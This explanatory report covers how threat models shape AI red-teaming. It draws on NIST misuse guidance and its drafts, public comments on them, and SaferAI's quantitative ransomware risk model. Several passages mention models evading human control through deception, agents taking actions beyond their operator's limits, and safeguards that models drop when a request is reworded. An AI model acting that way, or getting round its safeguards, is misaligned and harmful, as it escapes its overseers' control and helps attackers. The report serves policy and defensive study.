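# How threat models for dangerous AI capabilities shape red-teaming requirements

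## What threat models, red teams and standards bodies are

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, can attempt almost any task that a person does at a keyboard, which makes it hard to test. Engineers inspecting a bridge know what it is for and roughly what loads it will carry, but those inspecting a language model know much less about its uses and the demands it will face, and they could ask it a million questions without asking the one that mattered. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then the US government's AI testing centre, lists this difficulty first. People can apply such models in fields that the developer never considered, so the developer will struggle to foresee how someone might misuse them.

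Someone therefore has to decide which failures to look for, usually with a threat model, which is a structured account of who or what could cause harm with an AI model, by what steps, and with what result. A developer can use it to work out what to test, who should do the testing, and what result would be bad enough to hold back a release. A developer without one can still run tests, but will find it hard to explain what passing them means.

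### Actors, capabilities and harms

Most threat models start from a threat actor, the person, group or state that the analyst assumes will misuse the model. The estimated risk depends on which actor the analyst chooses. A state weapons laboratory probably gains little from a chatbot's account of chemistry that its staff already know, while an amateur might gain a good deal. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accordingly treats misuse risk as depending not only on the model but also on the motives, resources and constraints of the people using it, how companies build it into products, and society's existing defences.

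The steps in an attack matter as much as the actor. A criminal gang that wants to extort money from a hospital, for example, has to choose a target, get into the network, lock up the records, negotiate, and collect the money without getting caught. A model might help a lot with some of these steps and not at all with others. According to the institute, serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, of which a model helps with only some, and the rest may require equipment, distribution or dealings in the physical world. The gang may also already have tools that work better than the model. Analysts use the term marginal risk for the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

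A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could materially contribute to severe harm. Many such abilities are also useful. For example, the ability to find flaws in a program helps both people who want to repair it and people who want to break in. The institute's draft takes its notion of a "dual-use" model from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order gave three examples of what such a model might do: make it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. It also covered models that someone could easily modify to do roughly these things, so a model could meet the definition even if it performed poorly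 as trained.

Toby Shevlane and colleagues made an early case for deliberately testing for such abilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They argued that developers need to find out what dangerous things a model can do and how inclined it is to do them, and that the answers should inform decisions about training, release and security.

The order's third example differs in kind from the other two because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Loss of control is harm from a model that acts against its operator's intentions, whether or not anyone intended harm. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) drew a usable line between the two. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and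 Response* (2026) defines a control incident by who gave the instruction. An event is a control incident if an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and those actions break the limits the operator set. If an attacker hid an instruction in a web page and the agent followed it, the agencies count the action as instructed and look for the cause in the attack.

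Investigators may find that line hard to apply. An operator who asks for a result rarely lists every forbidden way of getting it, and because the agencies' definition covers implicit policies as well as explicit ones, people can disagree about what the operator had implicitly ruled out.

### What AI took from computer security

Threat modelling and red-teaming both came to AI from computer security, where defenders had long used them together. A security engineer who models the threats to a records system asks what an intruder would want from it, who the intruder might be, and how they would try to get in. A red team then plays that intruder. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats this imitation of a realistic adversary as the defining feature of red-teaming. It also lists other practices that came with it: written rules of engagement, shared libraries of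 tools, and a settled procedure for reporting flaws to a system's owner before the public.

The software's role did not carry over to AI as easily. In ordinary computer security, the system is the target. That still happens with AI, for instance when a thief tries to steal a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But in a misuse case, the attacker uses the model as a tool against a victim elsewhere, and in a loss-of-control case, the model itself is the adversary. Sinha and colleagues see a partial precedent for loss of control in how security teams plan for a disloyal employee.

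They also think that AI red-teaming has abandoned too much of the older discipline. They plotted the results of an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported planning before the exercise, or scanning or analysis of the wider system for vulnerabilities, and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do, since companies have little reason to write up their planning, but reporting alone is unlikely to explain so complete a gap.

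Sinha and colleagues propose treating AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming. Others object that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that the cyber framework would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care about the distinction and take the easiest way in. That seems right for break-ins but is less convincing for misuse, where a person may just open an account and ask for help, and where judging the answer takes knowledge of chemistry or virology that a security team doesn't normally have. Sinha and colleagues partly concede this when they advise cyber teams to consult chemists and virologists about weapons.

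### Two activities that share the name red-teaming

People use "red-teaming" to mean both measuring what a model can do and testing whether its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring how customers use it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute refers to both when it writes that an assessor must understand how a malicious actor might exploit a model's capabilities "or circumvent safeguards".

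Measuring capability, more exactly called capability evaluation, means trying to get the best performance out of a model. If a model does badly on a set of hacking exercises but refused to attempt half of them, the score reflects its refusal training and is a poor measure of its hacking skill. To measure the skill, testers coax the model, give it tools, or use a version without refusal training.

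To test safeguards, a team takes the product as customers will get it and tries to obtain help that the safeguards should block. One success proves that the safeguards have a hole, but a week without success shows only that this team did not find one with the methods and time it had. The institute's draft described safeguards in early 2025 as often brittle, with models refusing a harmful request and then complying once the user reworded it or added some text.

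A reader of test results needs to know whether the tests measured a model's dangerous skills or its safeguards. Weak safeguards are a minor problem if the model has no dangerous skills, but if those skills are strong, safety depends entirely on the safeguards. A developer who reports only that the model refused every harmful question leaves open the more alarming question of whether it has dangerous skills. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, Sinha and colleagues point out, it faces adversaries with full access to the model and cannot repair a flaw after release. The argument that the model is safe must then rest mostly on measurements of its capabilities.

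The same split applies to loss of control, though here the safeguards have to hold against the model rather than a user. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers red-team the measures that confine an AI agent before relying on them, using both human and AI attackers. They would allow AI attackers only where a stray action could not damage critical systems.

### Standards bodies, guidelines and laws

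Two companies that both announce they have tested a model for cyber misuse may have done entirely different things. Standards bodies address this problem by setting common terms, measurements and procedures, so that results from different places can be compared. Some are private, such as the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national bodies. NIST is a government agency within the US Department of Commerce, but it describes the American approach to standards as "private sector-led". It lists innovation and competition among the goals of AI standards, along with less harm and more public trust.

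Most of what NIST publishes on AI testing is voluntary guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. The misuse guideline, for example, sets objectives that organisations "should aim to meet" and lets each one do so "in a manner they deem appropriate". With a legal requirement, a legislature or regulator decides who must comply, and an authority can investigate and punish those who do not. Executive Order 14110 combined the two in its passage on red-teaming guidelines, which required the Secretary of Commerce to produce the guidelines but did not require developers to follow them.

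Guidelines usually go through public drafts. NIST publishes a text, invites comments for some weeks or months, and revises it. The misuse guideline was in its second public draft in January 2025. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on standardised tests that run without human graders, was open for comment until 31 March 2026 and is also for voluntary adoption. The latest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened for comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it.

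Voluntary guidance can still gain legal weight. A legislature can write it into a statute, a customer can write it into a contract, and a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The US government is a large customer, and NIST has agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to help evaluate AI systems when the government buys them.

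### NIST's AI centre and its three names

One small unit inside NIST does most of this work. It began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick criticised regulation in the guise of national security and promised, as MeriTalk reported, that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the guidelines were voluntary. According to NIST (2025), the centre stayed within NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. A consortium of outside organisations that works with NIST also dropped "Safety" from its title, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

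The third name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It was in use by 12 October 2026, presumably because of an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The "SI" in recent NIST titles therefore means what nearly everyone else calls AI, regardless of how intelligent the systems are.

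The centre's remit has changed less than its names might suggest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists making voluntary agreements with developers, helping with voluntary standards, and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It adds assessing foreign systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It is less clear who directs the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House to be closer to decisions on AI policy.

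### From a harm category to a decision

There are several steps between a broad worry, such as cyberattack, and a company's decision about a particular model. A hypothetical example shows how they connect.

1. **Harm category.** A law, a standard or a company's own policy names a class of harm to assess. Here it is cyberattack.
2. **Threat profile.** This is NIST's term for one entry in a threat model: an actor, a chain of tasks, the model's part in them, and the harm. An analyst writes down that a small gang without expert hackers might use the model to get into a hospital's network and extort money.
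3. **Test task.** Nobody can try this on a real hospital, so testers build a practice network and see how far the model gets. Such a stand-in is a proxy task.
4. **Red-team exercise.** A team with about the skill, time and money of the gang tries to get the same help out of the finished product, past its safeguards.
5. **Capability threshold.** The developer has said beforehand what level of ability would lead it to add safeguards or limit release, and compares the results with that level.
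6. **Decision.** The developer releases the model, restricts it, strengthens the safeguards and tests again, or holds it back.

Real companies do not always take the steps in this order, and an incident can make them rewrite a profile they thought they had finished. Early mistakes also affect later steps. If the analyst picks the wrong gang, the results will be about the wrong attacker, however good the practice network and red team are. Tests can also mislead. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cautions that a cheap early benchmark may point to a dangerous capability that a more realistic test then fails to confirm.

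## How a threat profile is built

The misuse guideline, NIST AI 800-1, gives step-by-step instructions for writing a threat profile. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a much longer one in January 2025. In between, it received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Comparing the drafts shows which objections led the institute to change the guideline.

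In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guideline, threat profiles are part of Objective 1, which is to identify potential misuse risk. This objective has three practices: forecast what the planned model will be able to do, write threat profiles for it, and assess how likely and how damaging each threat is. Developers should do all three before they build the model.

Starting early matters because strong security can take a long time to arrange. If a profile shows that a thief with a copy of the model could do serious harm, the developer needs that security in place before the model exists. The institute even advises developers not to build a model whose safety depends on secrecy until they have dealt adequately with the risk of theft.

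### Forecasting from models already in use

Because developers can't test a model before it exists, Practice 1.1 has them start with deployed models that have similar abilities, which the institute calls proxy models. (A proxy model differs from a proxy task.) For each proxy model, the developer collects evidence on how often people misuse it, how much it helps them with harmful or dual-use work in practice, and how well its safeguards hold. Models that many people use and study take priority, but less similar ones can also be informative. If a weaker model already presents a risk, the institute wants developers to prioritize measuring that risk in the stronger one.

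The forecast may still be poor. More data, computing power or parameters often make a model better, but the institute warns that they predict any particular dangerous ability only imprecisely. It asks developers to judge their uncertainty by how much the new model differs from its proxies, and by how reliable and complete the tests of those proxies were. A developer who cannot rule out a dangerous ability should consider measuring more often during training and planning more safeguards. The developer can also let experts experiment freely with partly trained versions to look for misuses nobody had thought of.

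The U.S. AI Safety Institute's July 2024 draft put these steps in the opposite order, starting with threat profiles and ending with the capability forecast. The new order ties each profile to an estimate of what the model might actually do, which should reduce the number of far-fetched profiles. However, a developer who starts with the record of existing models may never write down a threat that requires an ability no deployed model has shown, and a more capable model could well introduce such threats. The institute's partial remedy is to have developers check their profiles for gaps against real data, case studies or expert opinion, and plan from the start to add new profiles.

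### The four fields

The four fields of a threat profile come from Practice 1.2: actor, chain of tasks, the model's relevance to each task, and harm.

The glossary of the same draft lists a different set of four elements: the malicious task the actor might accomplish with the model, the actor, how the actor could use the model for that task, and how this could cause harm. The two lists overlap, but they could produce different profiles. For the gang that wants to extort money from a hospital, an analyst working from the glossary could write that the gang uses the model to break into the network, add a line on the danger to patients, and stop. An analyst working from Practice 1.2 has to set out the whole chain of tasks, including negotiating and collecting the money, and note whether the model helps with each. Recording that the model doesn't help with three tasks out of five, for example,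 will give the analyst a more sober idea of how much it matters.

The glossary's wording is better in one respect, because it requires the analyst to explain how a break-in would end up hurting someone. Practice 1.2 requires only the harm, so "disruption of a hospital" would be enough.

The July 2024 draft had three fields for a threat profile (the capabilities of concern, the actor and the malicious tasks) and no glossary entry for the term. A developer could fill in all three without considering which parts of an attack the model does not affect.

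The institute suggests that developers also keep a description of how they chose the profiles and why they think the coverage is adequate. This is probably the hardest document to write well, because nobody can show that a list of threats is complete. Readers can at least see what the developer considered and left out.

For chemical and biological misuse, the institute thinks detailed profiles are necessary mainly when a model may advance what malicious actors can do. In other cases a simpler method, such as comparison with proxy models, is usually enough. In comments on the July 2024 draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, had similarly suggested fewer and less detailed profiles for developers who train a model with less than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That threshold is easy to check but only roughly tracks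 danger, as they acknowledged. The institute's criterion tracks danger more closely, but to apply it a developer must first forecast what the model will be able to do, and the forecast may be wrong.

### Types of attacker

In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the institute separates states from everyone else. States often have teams of expert scientists, extensive resources and specialised facilities, and they may be pursuing national strategy. Other actors usually have less of everything and different motives. The institute describes three of them:

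- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possibly access to relevant facilities;
- an individual with advanced scientific training, such as a PhD in a relevant field;
- a lone person or small group with malicious intent but little expertise and few resources.

An analyst can compare these actors on four dimensions: their scientific expertise and laboratory experience, the time they have and the constraints they work under, their ability to acquire materials, and their access to AI models and skill in using them. Skill with AI probably deserves its own dimension because people who have it may not have laboratory skill, and vice versa. An accomplished chemist may be much worse than a teenager at getting useful work out of a chatbot.

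The institute suggests paying particular attention to less sophisticated actors and the barriers they face. It groups these barriers into technical, operational and motivational ones, and expects models to help more readily with scientific problems than with getting specialised equipment. Motivational barriers are easy to overlook. A model that makes a daunting project look manageable, or removes the need for accomplices, could change who attempts it, even if it tells them nothing they couldn't have found in a library.

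AI companies don't usually know much about real attackers. The institute therefore proposes that developers contribute their knowledge of the model, while US government agencies contribute their knowledge of threat actors and past incidents and even supply suitable profiles for testing. This is sensible, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to check. The institute says that the general framework, the broad categories of actor and the dimensions of comparison may be useful to publish, but that detailed profiles may be better kept to a limited group.

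### One ability, two profiles

A single ability can belong in several profiles. The institute gives the example of automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a state might use differently. It doesn't write out the two profiles, but its appendix on cyber misuse contains enough to sketch them.

| Field | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Hackers who want money | Hackers associated with a government, with geopolitical aims |
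| Chain of tasks | Find a flaw, exploit it, then extort money from the victim | Find a flaw, exploit it, then spy or carry out sabotage |
| The model's part | Help with finding flaws that the group could not otherwise afford to find | Help with finding more flaws with the same staff |
| Harm | A large rise in cybercrime | More espionage, or disruption of critical infrastructure |

The entries for the model's part are illustrative, since the institute does not say which actor would get which kind of help. It distinguishes three kinds. With automation, attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources. With attainment, more of their attacks succeed, for example because they can adopt a technique that used to be too expensive. With accessibility, people who previously could not carry out such an attack can now do so. The institute cites the high price of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's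 maker does not yet know about, as evidence that many actors still cannot get them. Accessibility suggests another profile for the same ability, in which the actor is a newcomer and the model guides them through each stage.

Even these profiles are coarse. The institute notes that defenders subdivide both groups by goal and by sophistication, which depends on whether the attackers build their own tools or use ready-made ones. "Finding flaws" also ranges widely in difficulty, from spotting common mistakes in websites to discovering weaknesses in well-defended operating systems. Attackers also need different levels of reliability. Someone experimenting on a private copy of a program can let the model fail a thousand times, whereas an attack on a closely monitored system may have to work on the first attempt.

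Attackers already automate parts of their work with ordinary software, so a profile should identify a bottleneck that this software doesn't remove. The institute suggests looking for one in the economics of crime. Some targets are safe today only because attacking them would earn too little to justify an expert's time, and a model that made attacks cheap could put them at risk even if it were no better at hacking than the expert.

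### Likelihood, impact and marginal risk

In Practice 1.3, the developer turns each profile into a risk assessment by estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. These estimates take into account how many malicious actors there may be, what they want, and whether they are willing and able to act. Some of the estimates can be numerical. The developer wants to know the marginal risk, so the assessment starts from what attackers could do without the new model.

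The institute counts existing tools because it has observed that some actors already have a good chance of success by certain routes, so the model makes less difference to them. Two profiles may therefore describe the same severe harm but very different marginal risks.

Physical barriers matter because a lack of knowledge is often not what stops people. According to the institute, existing controls, such as those on dangerous materials, may affect the real risk much more than a model's abilities do. An actor who gets past the technical barriers to a weapon but not the operational ones may still be unable to do much harm. Society's defences also affect the risk. If hospitals keep good backups and can restore their records in a day, the gang has less leverage, however easily it got in. The institute asks developers to revise their estimates up or down when such conditions change.

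In its July 2024 draft, the institute told developers to compare a model with the other resources available to an actor. It gave this idea of marginal risk much more prominence in its January 2025 draft, and NIST lists this among the main changes.

The baseline for marginal risk is a problem because the institute counts existing AI models among the tools attackers already have. Suppose five companies release equally capable models in the same month. The first company adds nearly all the risk, and each of the other four can truthfully report that it added very little, because withholding its model would protect hardly anyone. A company's result would then depend on the order of release, and total risk could rise substantially while most of the companies reported adding little. Developers can limit this problem by checking how easily attackers can get access to existing models. A rival's model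 that requires identity checks and is monitored is less available to a criminal than one anybody can download.

### How specific a public guideline can be

The institute received comments on both drafts, many of them about threat profiles. *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), from the US policy research organisation RAND, called for more specific recommendations on threat profiles, risk thresholds and bounty programmes, which reward people who find flaws.

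The January 2025 draft partly addresses this. It adds two long appendices to the July 2024 draft, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse, which give developers types of actor, outline scenarios and questions to work through. Developers still have to build a profile from this material. The appendices also leave out several misuses that the institute names in its introduction, including nuclear weapons, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery of real people.

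A public threat profile has to be somewhat vague, since a fully worked profile of a biological attack would help an attacker. How much to publish is disputed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, recommended in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that developers' documentation be public by default, with an assessment of the risks of sharing. The U.S. AI Safety Institute prefers to decide case by case for biological and chemical risks. Both approaches allow secrecy, but under MIRI's, developers would have to give a reason for it.

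Who helps write a profile matters more when outsiders cannot read it. In July 2024 the institute suggested consulting external experts to find gaps in the profiles and recording who took part. Its January 2025 text on writing profiles mentions only "expert opinions". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, asked the institute to recommend independent experts explicitly, because employees have an interest in the outcome of a risk assessment (CDT, 2025). It accepted that some profiles draw on information too sensitive to share outside the company, but proposed protections against disclosure rather than exempting those profiles.

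CDT also wanted social scientists among the experts. This makes sense because any threat profile covers who would want to misuse a model and how such people behave. Machine-learning engineers can say what the model does, but they have no special knowledge of either question.

### What follows from uncertainty

MIRI argued that the present understanding of AI systems and threat modelling leaves great uncertainty about whether developers can carry out the recommendations effectively, so evaluations may create a false sense of security. This could happen with threat profiles. If nobody writes a profile for an attack, nobody designs a test for it, and the model's clean results look as reassuring as they would if the attack were impossible.

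SIIA, a trade association of software and information companies, also stressed the limits of measuring misuse risk, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from MIRI. MIRI thinks uncertainty often calls for greater caution, especially with powerful models. SIIA wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it could not offer technical guidance, which would presumably require less of developers. The institute moved somewhat towards SIIA's position, conceding in a footnote to the January 2025 draft that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science, and that its practices may then serve mainly to make progress towards them.

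The right lesson depends on what the developer is deciding. An unnecessary threat profile takes up some staff time, while a missing one could leave a serious danger untested, so there is a good case for erring towards inclusion when drawing up the list. Holding back a useful model because of one speculative profile is a much greater loss and needs better evidence. Schuett and colleagues complained that the July 2024 draft gave no guidance on how to produce the estimates that follow from profiles. They considered such estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether to release a model.

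MIRI's most practical proposal was that developers keep a track record of their capability predictions. After several models, anyone with access to the record could judge whether to trust the forecasts. The January 2025 draft includes a similar idea, a comparison of past risk assessments with the actual impact of proxy models, where that information is relevant and accessible. The July 2024 draft had suggested keeping a model's measured capabilities alongside the estimates made before its development, but this was removed from Objective 1 in the January draft.

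### Which harms come first

Whoever writes the profiles also chooses which harms get attention. The July 2024 draft explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (the tendency of models to state falsehoods). In a joint response, CDT and Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, called this a serious mistake. They argued that people can deliberately misuse a model to discriminate or spread falsehoods, and that developers will take the omission to mean these harms matter less.

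They also argued that harms interact. Non-consensual intimate imagery disproportionately targets women and LGBTQ+ people, and automated filters for training data often remove a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people. A developer who ignores these patterns may misread the attackers' motives and then build a safeguard that works badly for the people it should protect. This argument holds even if bias in general belongs in another document, because it concerns the quality of a profile that the institute already wants.

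The institute kept its focus on public safety. It removed the sentence that named the excluded harms, said more generally that the guideline does not address every important risk, and pointed developers to other NIST guidance. CDT, this time commenting alone, called the new draft "a marked improvement" and agreed that one document could not cover everything. CDT asked only that developers not treat an omission as permission to ignore a risk.

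The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics and biological threats, argued for a narrower focus in its comment on the July 2024 draft of *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It argued that nobody can evaluate a model for every conceivable biological accident or crime, so developers should begin with pandemic-scale risks and rank the capabilities within each threat profile. It observed that the few published studies tested for different risks on different assumptions, partly because no one had agreed on which threats mattered most. It considered broad questions, such as whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning", too ambiguous to be good tests.

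The January 2025 draft reflects much of this. The first scenario in its biological appendix is a transmissible agent that could start an epidemic or pandemic, and the institute gives such agents special weight when it discusses severity. The centre welcomed the change in its second comment, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues, 2025).

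Ranking harms by how bad they could be conflicts with ranking them by how often they happen. A pandemic could kill millions, but there have been so few biological attacks that, as the institute admits, even the baseline risk is hard to estimate. Abusive imagery harms people every day and leaves plenty of evidence. Multiplying likelihood by impact resolves the conflict only if both estimates are reliable, and for pandemics the likelihood is close to guesswork. The institute never announces a ranking, but it effectively places weapons and hacking above imagery by writing detailed appendices for the first two and none for the third.

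Hanke and colleagues still had two complaints about what the guideline covers. First, it largely excludes AI models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. The institute lists novel biological agents among its threats, and these specialised models are the most likely to help design such agents, but the institute says they need other methods of evaluation. Hanke and colleagues wanted the largest of them included. Second, they wanted more attention to whether a general chatbot could help an unskilled person use a specialised model.

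Hanke and colleagues also asked the institute to give accidental harm more prominence. They expect a significant share of harm to come from well-meaning people, such as a researcher who follows a model's instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. The institute excludes accidental harm from the guideline as a whole, but one sentence in the biological appendix says that organisations may also consider unintentional harm by people who lack safety expertise.

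Loss of control fits the format even less well. A profile can list a careless researcher as the actor, but with loss of control there may be nobody to list. MIRI accepted that the guideline was about misuse and asked for future guidance on accidents and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices on control incidents that supply some of this guidance, but mainly for organisations preparing to handle such incidents, not for developers deciding before training which ones to expect.

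## How likelihood and harm are estimated

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guideline lets developers choose how to estimate likelihood and harm. In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, proposed a method in three papers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) notes that researchers often build scenarios and estimate risks separately. The two need to be combined to show both how harm would come about and which threat to deal with first. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) combines them, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the combined method to cyberattacks.

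### From a scenario to a formula

The method starts by choosing scenarios. Murray and colleagues combined existing lists of attackers, targets and kinds of attack, which gave 560 combinations, far too many to model. They narrowed these to nine by favouring realistic scenarios with a history of real attacks and dropping near-duplicates and those where they expected AI to make no difference. The nine range from amateurs diverting a company's invoice payments to a state's best hackers stealing weapons designs. Each is in effect a threat profile with numerical estimates. They always measure harm in US dollars, so a blackout that kills people counts only for its economic cost.

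One of the nine is close to the hospital example used earlier. A gang of about ten people, with about $1 million to spend, breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its files, locks the originals and demands a ransom of around $100,000. The expected loss from all such attacks in a year is a product of four factors:

Annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

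The first two factors are separate because AI could affect them differently, by attracting new criminals or by letting existing ones work faster.

The probability of success needs further splitting, since an attack has many steps. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. If the gang has to complete every step, its chance of success is

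P<sub>π</sub> = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>k</sub>

where π is the path the attack takes, k is the number of steps on it, and p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>k</sub> are the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If there are several paths to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is

P<sub>success</sub> = 1 − (1 − P<sub>path,1</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>path,2</sub>) × … × (1 − P<sub>path,K</sub>)

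where K is the number of paths and P<sub>path,1</sub> to P<sub>path,K</sub> are their chances of success. Each bracket is the chance that one path fails. Their product is the chance that all of them fail, provided that the paths fail independently.

It is hard to know how finely to split an attack into steps. Narrow steps are easier for experts to judge and easier to match with tests of AI ability. But a list of narrow steps will leave out some of the ways real attackers might get in. An expert who judges the attack as a whole may allow for these without naming them.

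### The baseline for one attack

The next step is to estimate the risk without useful AI. The baseline figures come from past cases and from reports by security companies and government agencies. One outside expert reviews each scenario. Most of these figures are unavoidably rough, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks.

Murray and colleagues published the ranges for three steps of the ransomware scenario as part of a test of their review process. They replaced three of the scenario's twelve probabilities with false ones, wrote reasons to support them, and sent the scenario to a reviewer, who knew it might contain planted errors. The table gives each best guess, with the 5% and 95% confidence limits in brackets.

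| Step | Original estimate | Planted estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the gang's own code on the company's computers | 50% (20% to 90%) | 85% (60% to 95%) | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% (40% to 80%) |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% (25% to 90%) | 90% (50% to 98%) | A little high |
| Collect files to use for extortion | 90% (75% to 95%) | 25% (10% to 40%) | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

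The reviewer moved every planted figure in the right direction, which Murray and colleagues take as evidence that the process works, at least for cyberattacks. The evidence is weak because it comes from one forewarned person and three numbers. The reviewer described a figure raised from 70% to 90% as only "a little high", so a smaller mistake could easily have gone unnoticed. The original estimates also come with a warning that their sources are weak.

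The three original best guesses multiply to 0.315 (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9), so the gang would complete all three steps about three times in ten. The low ends multiply to about 4% and the high ends to about 77%. These figures are only illustrative. A best guess is the most likely value, which may differ from the average, and the three estimates are unlikely to all be at their lowest unless something links them.

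Murray and colleagues therefore combine the estimates by simulation. They turn each range into a probability distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value is. A computer draws one value from each curve, multiplies them, and repeats this many times, which produces a spread of possible annual losses. For amounts such as the number of attackers, they use a curve whose average is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

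where μ is the average, a is the lowest possible value, m is the most likely value and b is the highest possible value.

### Asking experts what AI would change

There is no record of how much a given AI model helps a given gang, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate it from results on two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws from bounty programmes. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five from each. For each task, the experts imagined a model that could solve nothing harder reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimated how likely the gang would be to complete a certain step with that model's help, or how many attacks the gang would attempt.

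This approach is attractive because it can be reused. Once the experts have linked five levels of ability to five levels of risk, anyone can use a new model's score to look up a risk estimate, even for a model that doesn't exist yet.

The experts were a convenience sample. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists who had an established track record or had taken part in similar studies, and nine agreed. Each first worked alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and revised them alone. With ten factors and five tasks for each, every expert gave 50 such sets of answers per round. This took so much work that the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario.

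### How far the experts disagreed

The nine experts disagreed much more about amounts, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while an amount has no upper limit. Disagreement about amounts also grew as the imagined model became more capable.

An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually be less certain of it. Murray and colleagues tested this by correlating each expert's distance from the group average with the width of that expert's ranges. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, perhaps without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

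Many of the disagreements were more about criminals than about AI. Some experts expected a capable model to bring new gangs into ransomware. Others replied that the main barrier to working with an established ransomware group isn't technical, and that one group, LockBit, had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. The experts also split sharply over whether a model that is good at hacking would help to get a ransom paid. Nine cybersecurity specialists have no special authority on that question, which supports the Center for Democracy & Technology's request to include social scientists among the experts.

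### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security specialists with different backgrounds. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human ones. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of amounts were often lower, by up to 70%.

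Errors in amounts compound quickly because the formula multiplies the amounts together. If three factors are each 70% too low, the total is about 97% too low. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger than the language model's, in places more than ten times as large. A few very bad simulated outcomes pulled the human average above the middle half of the results.

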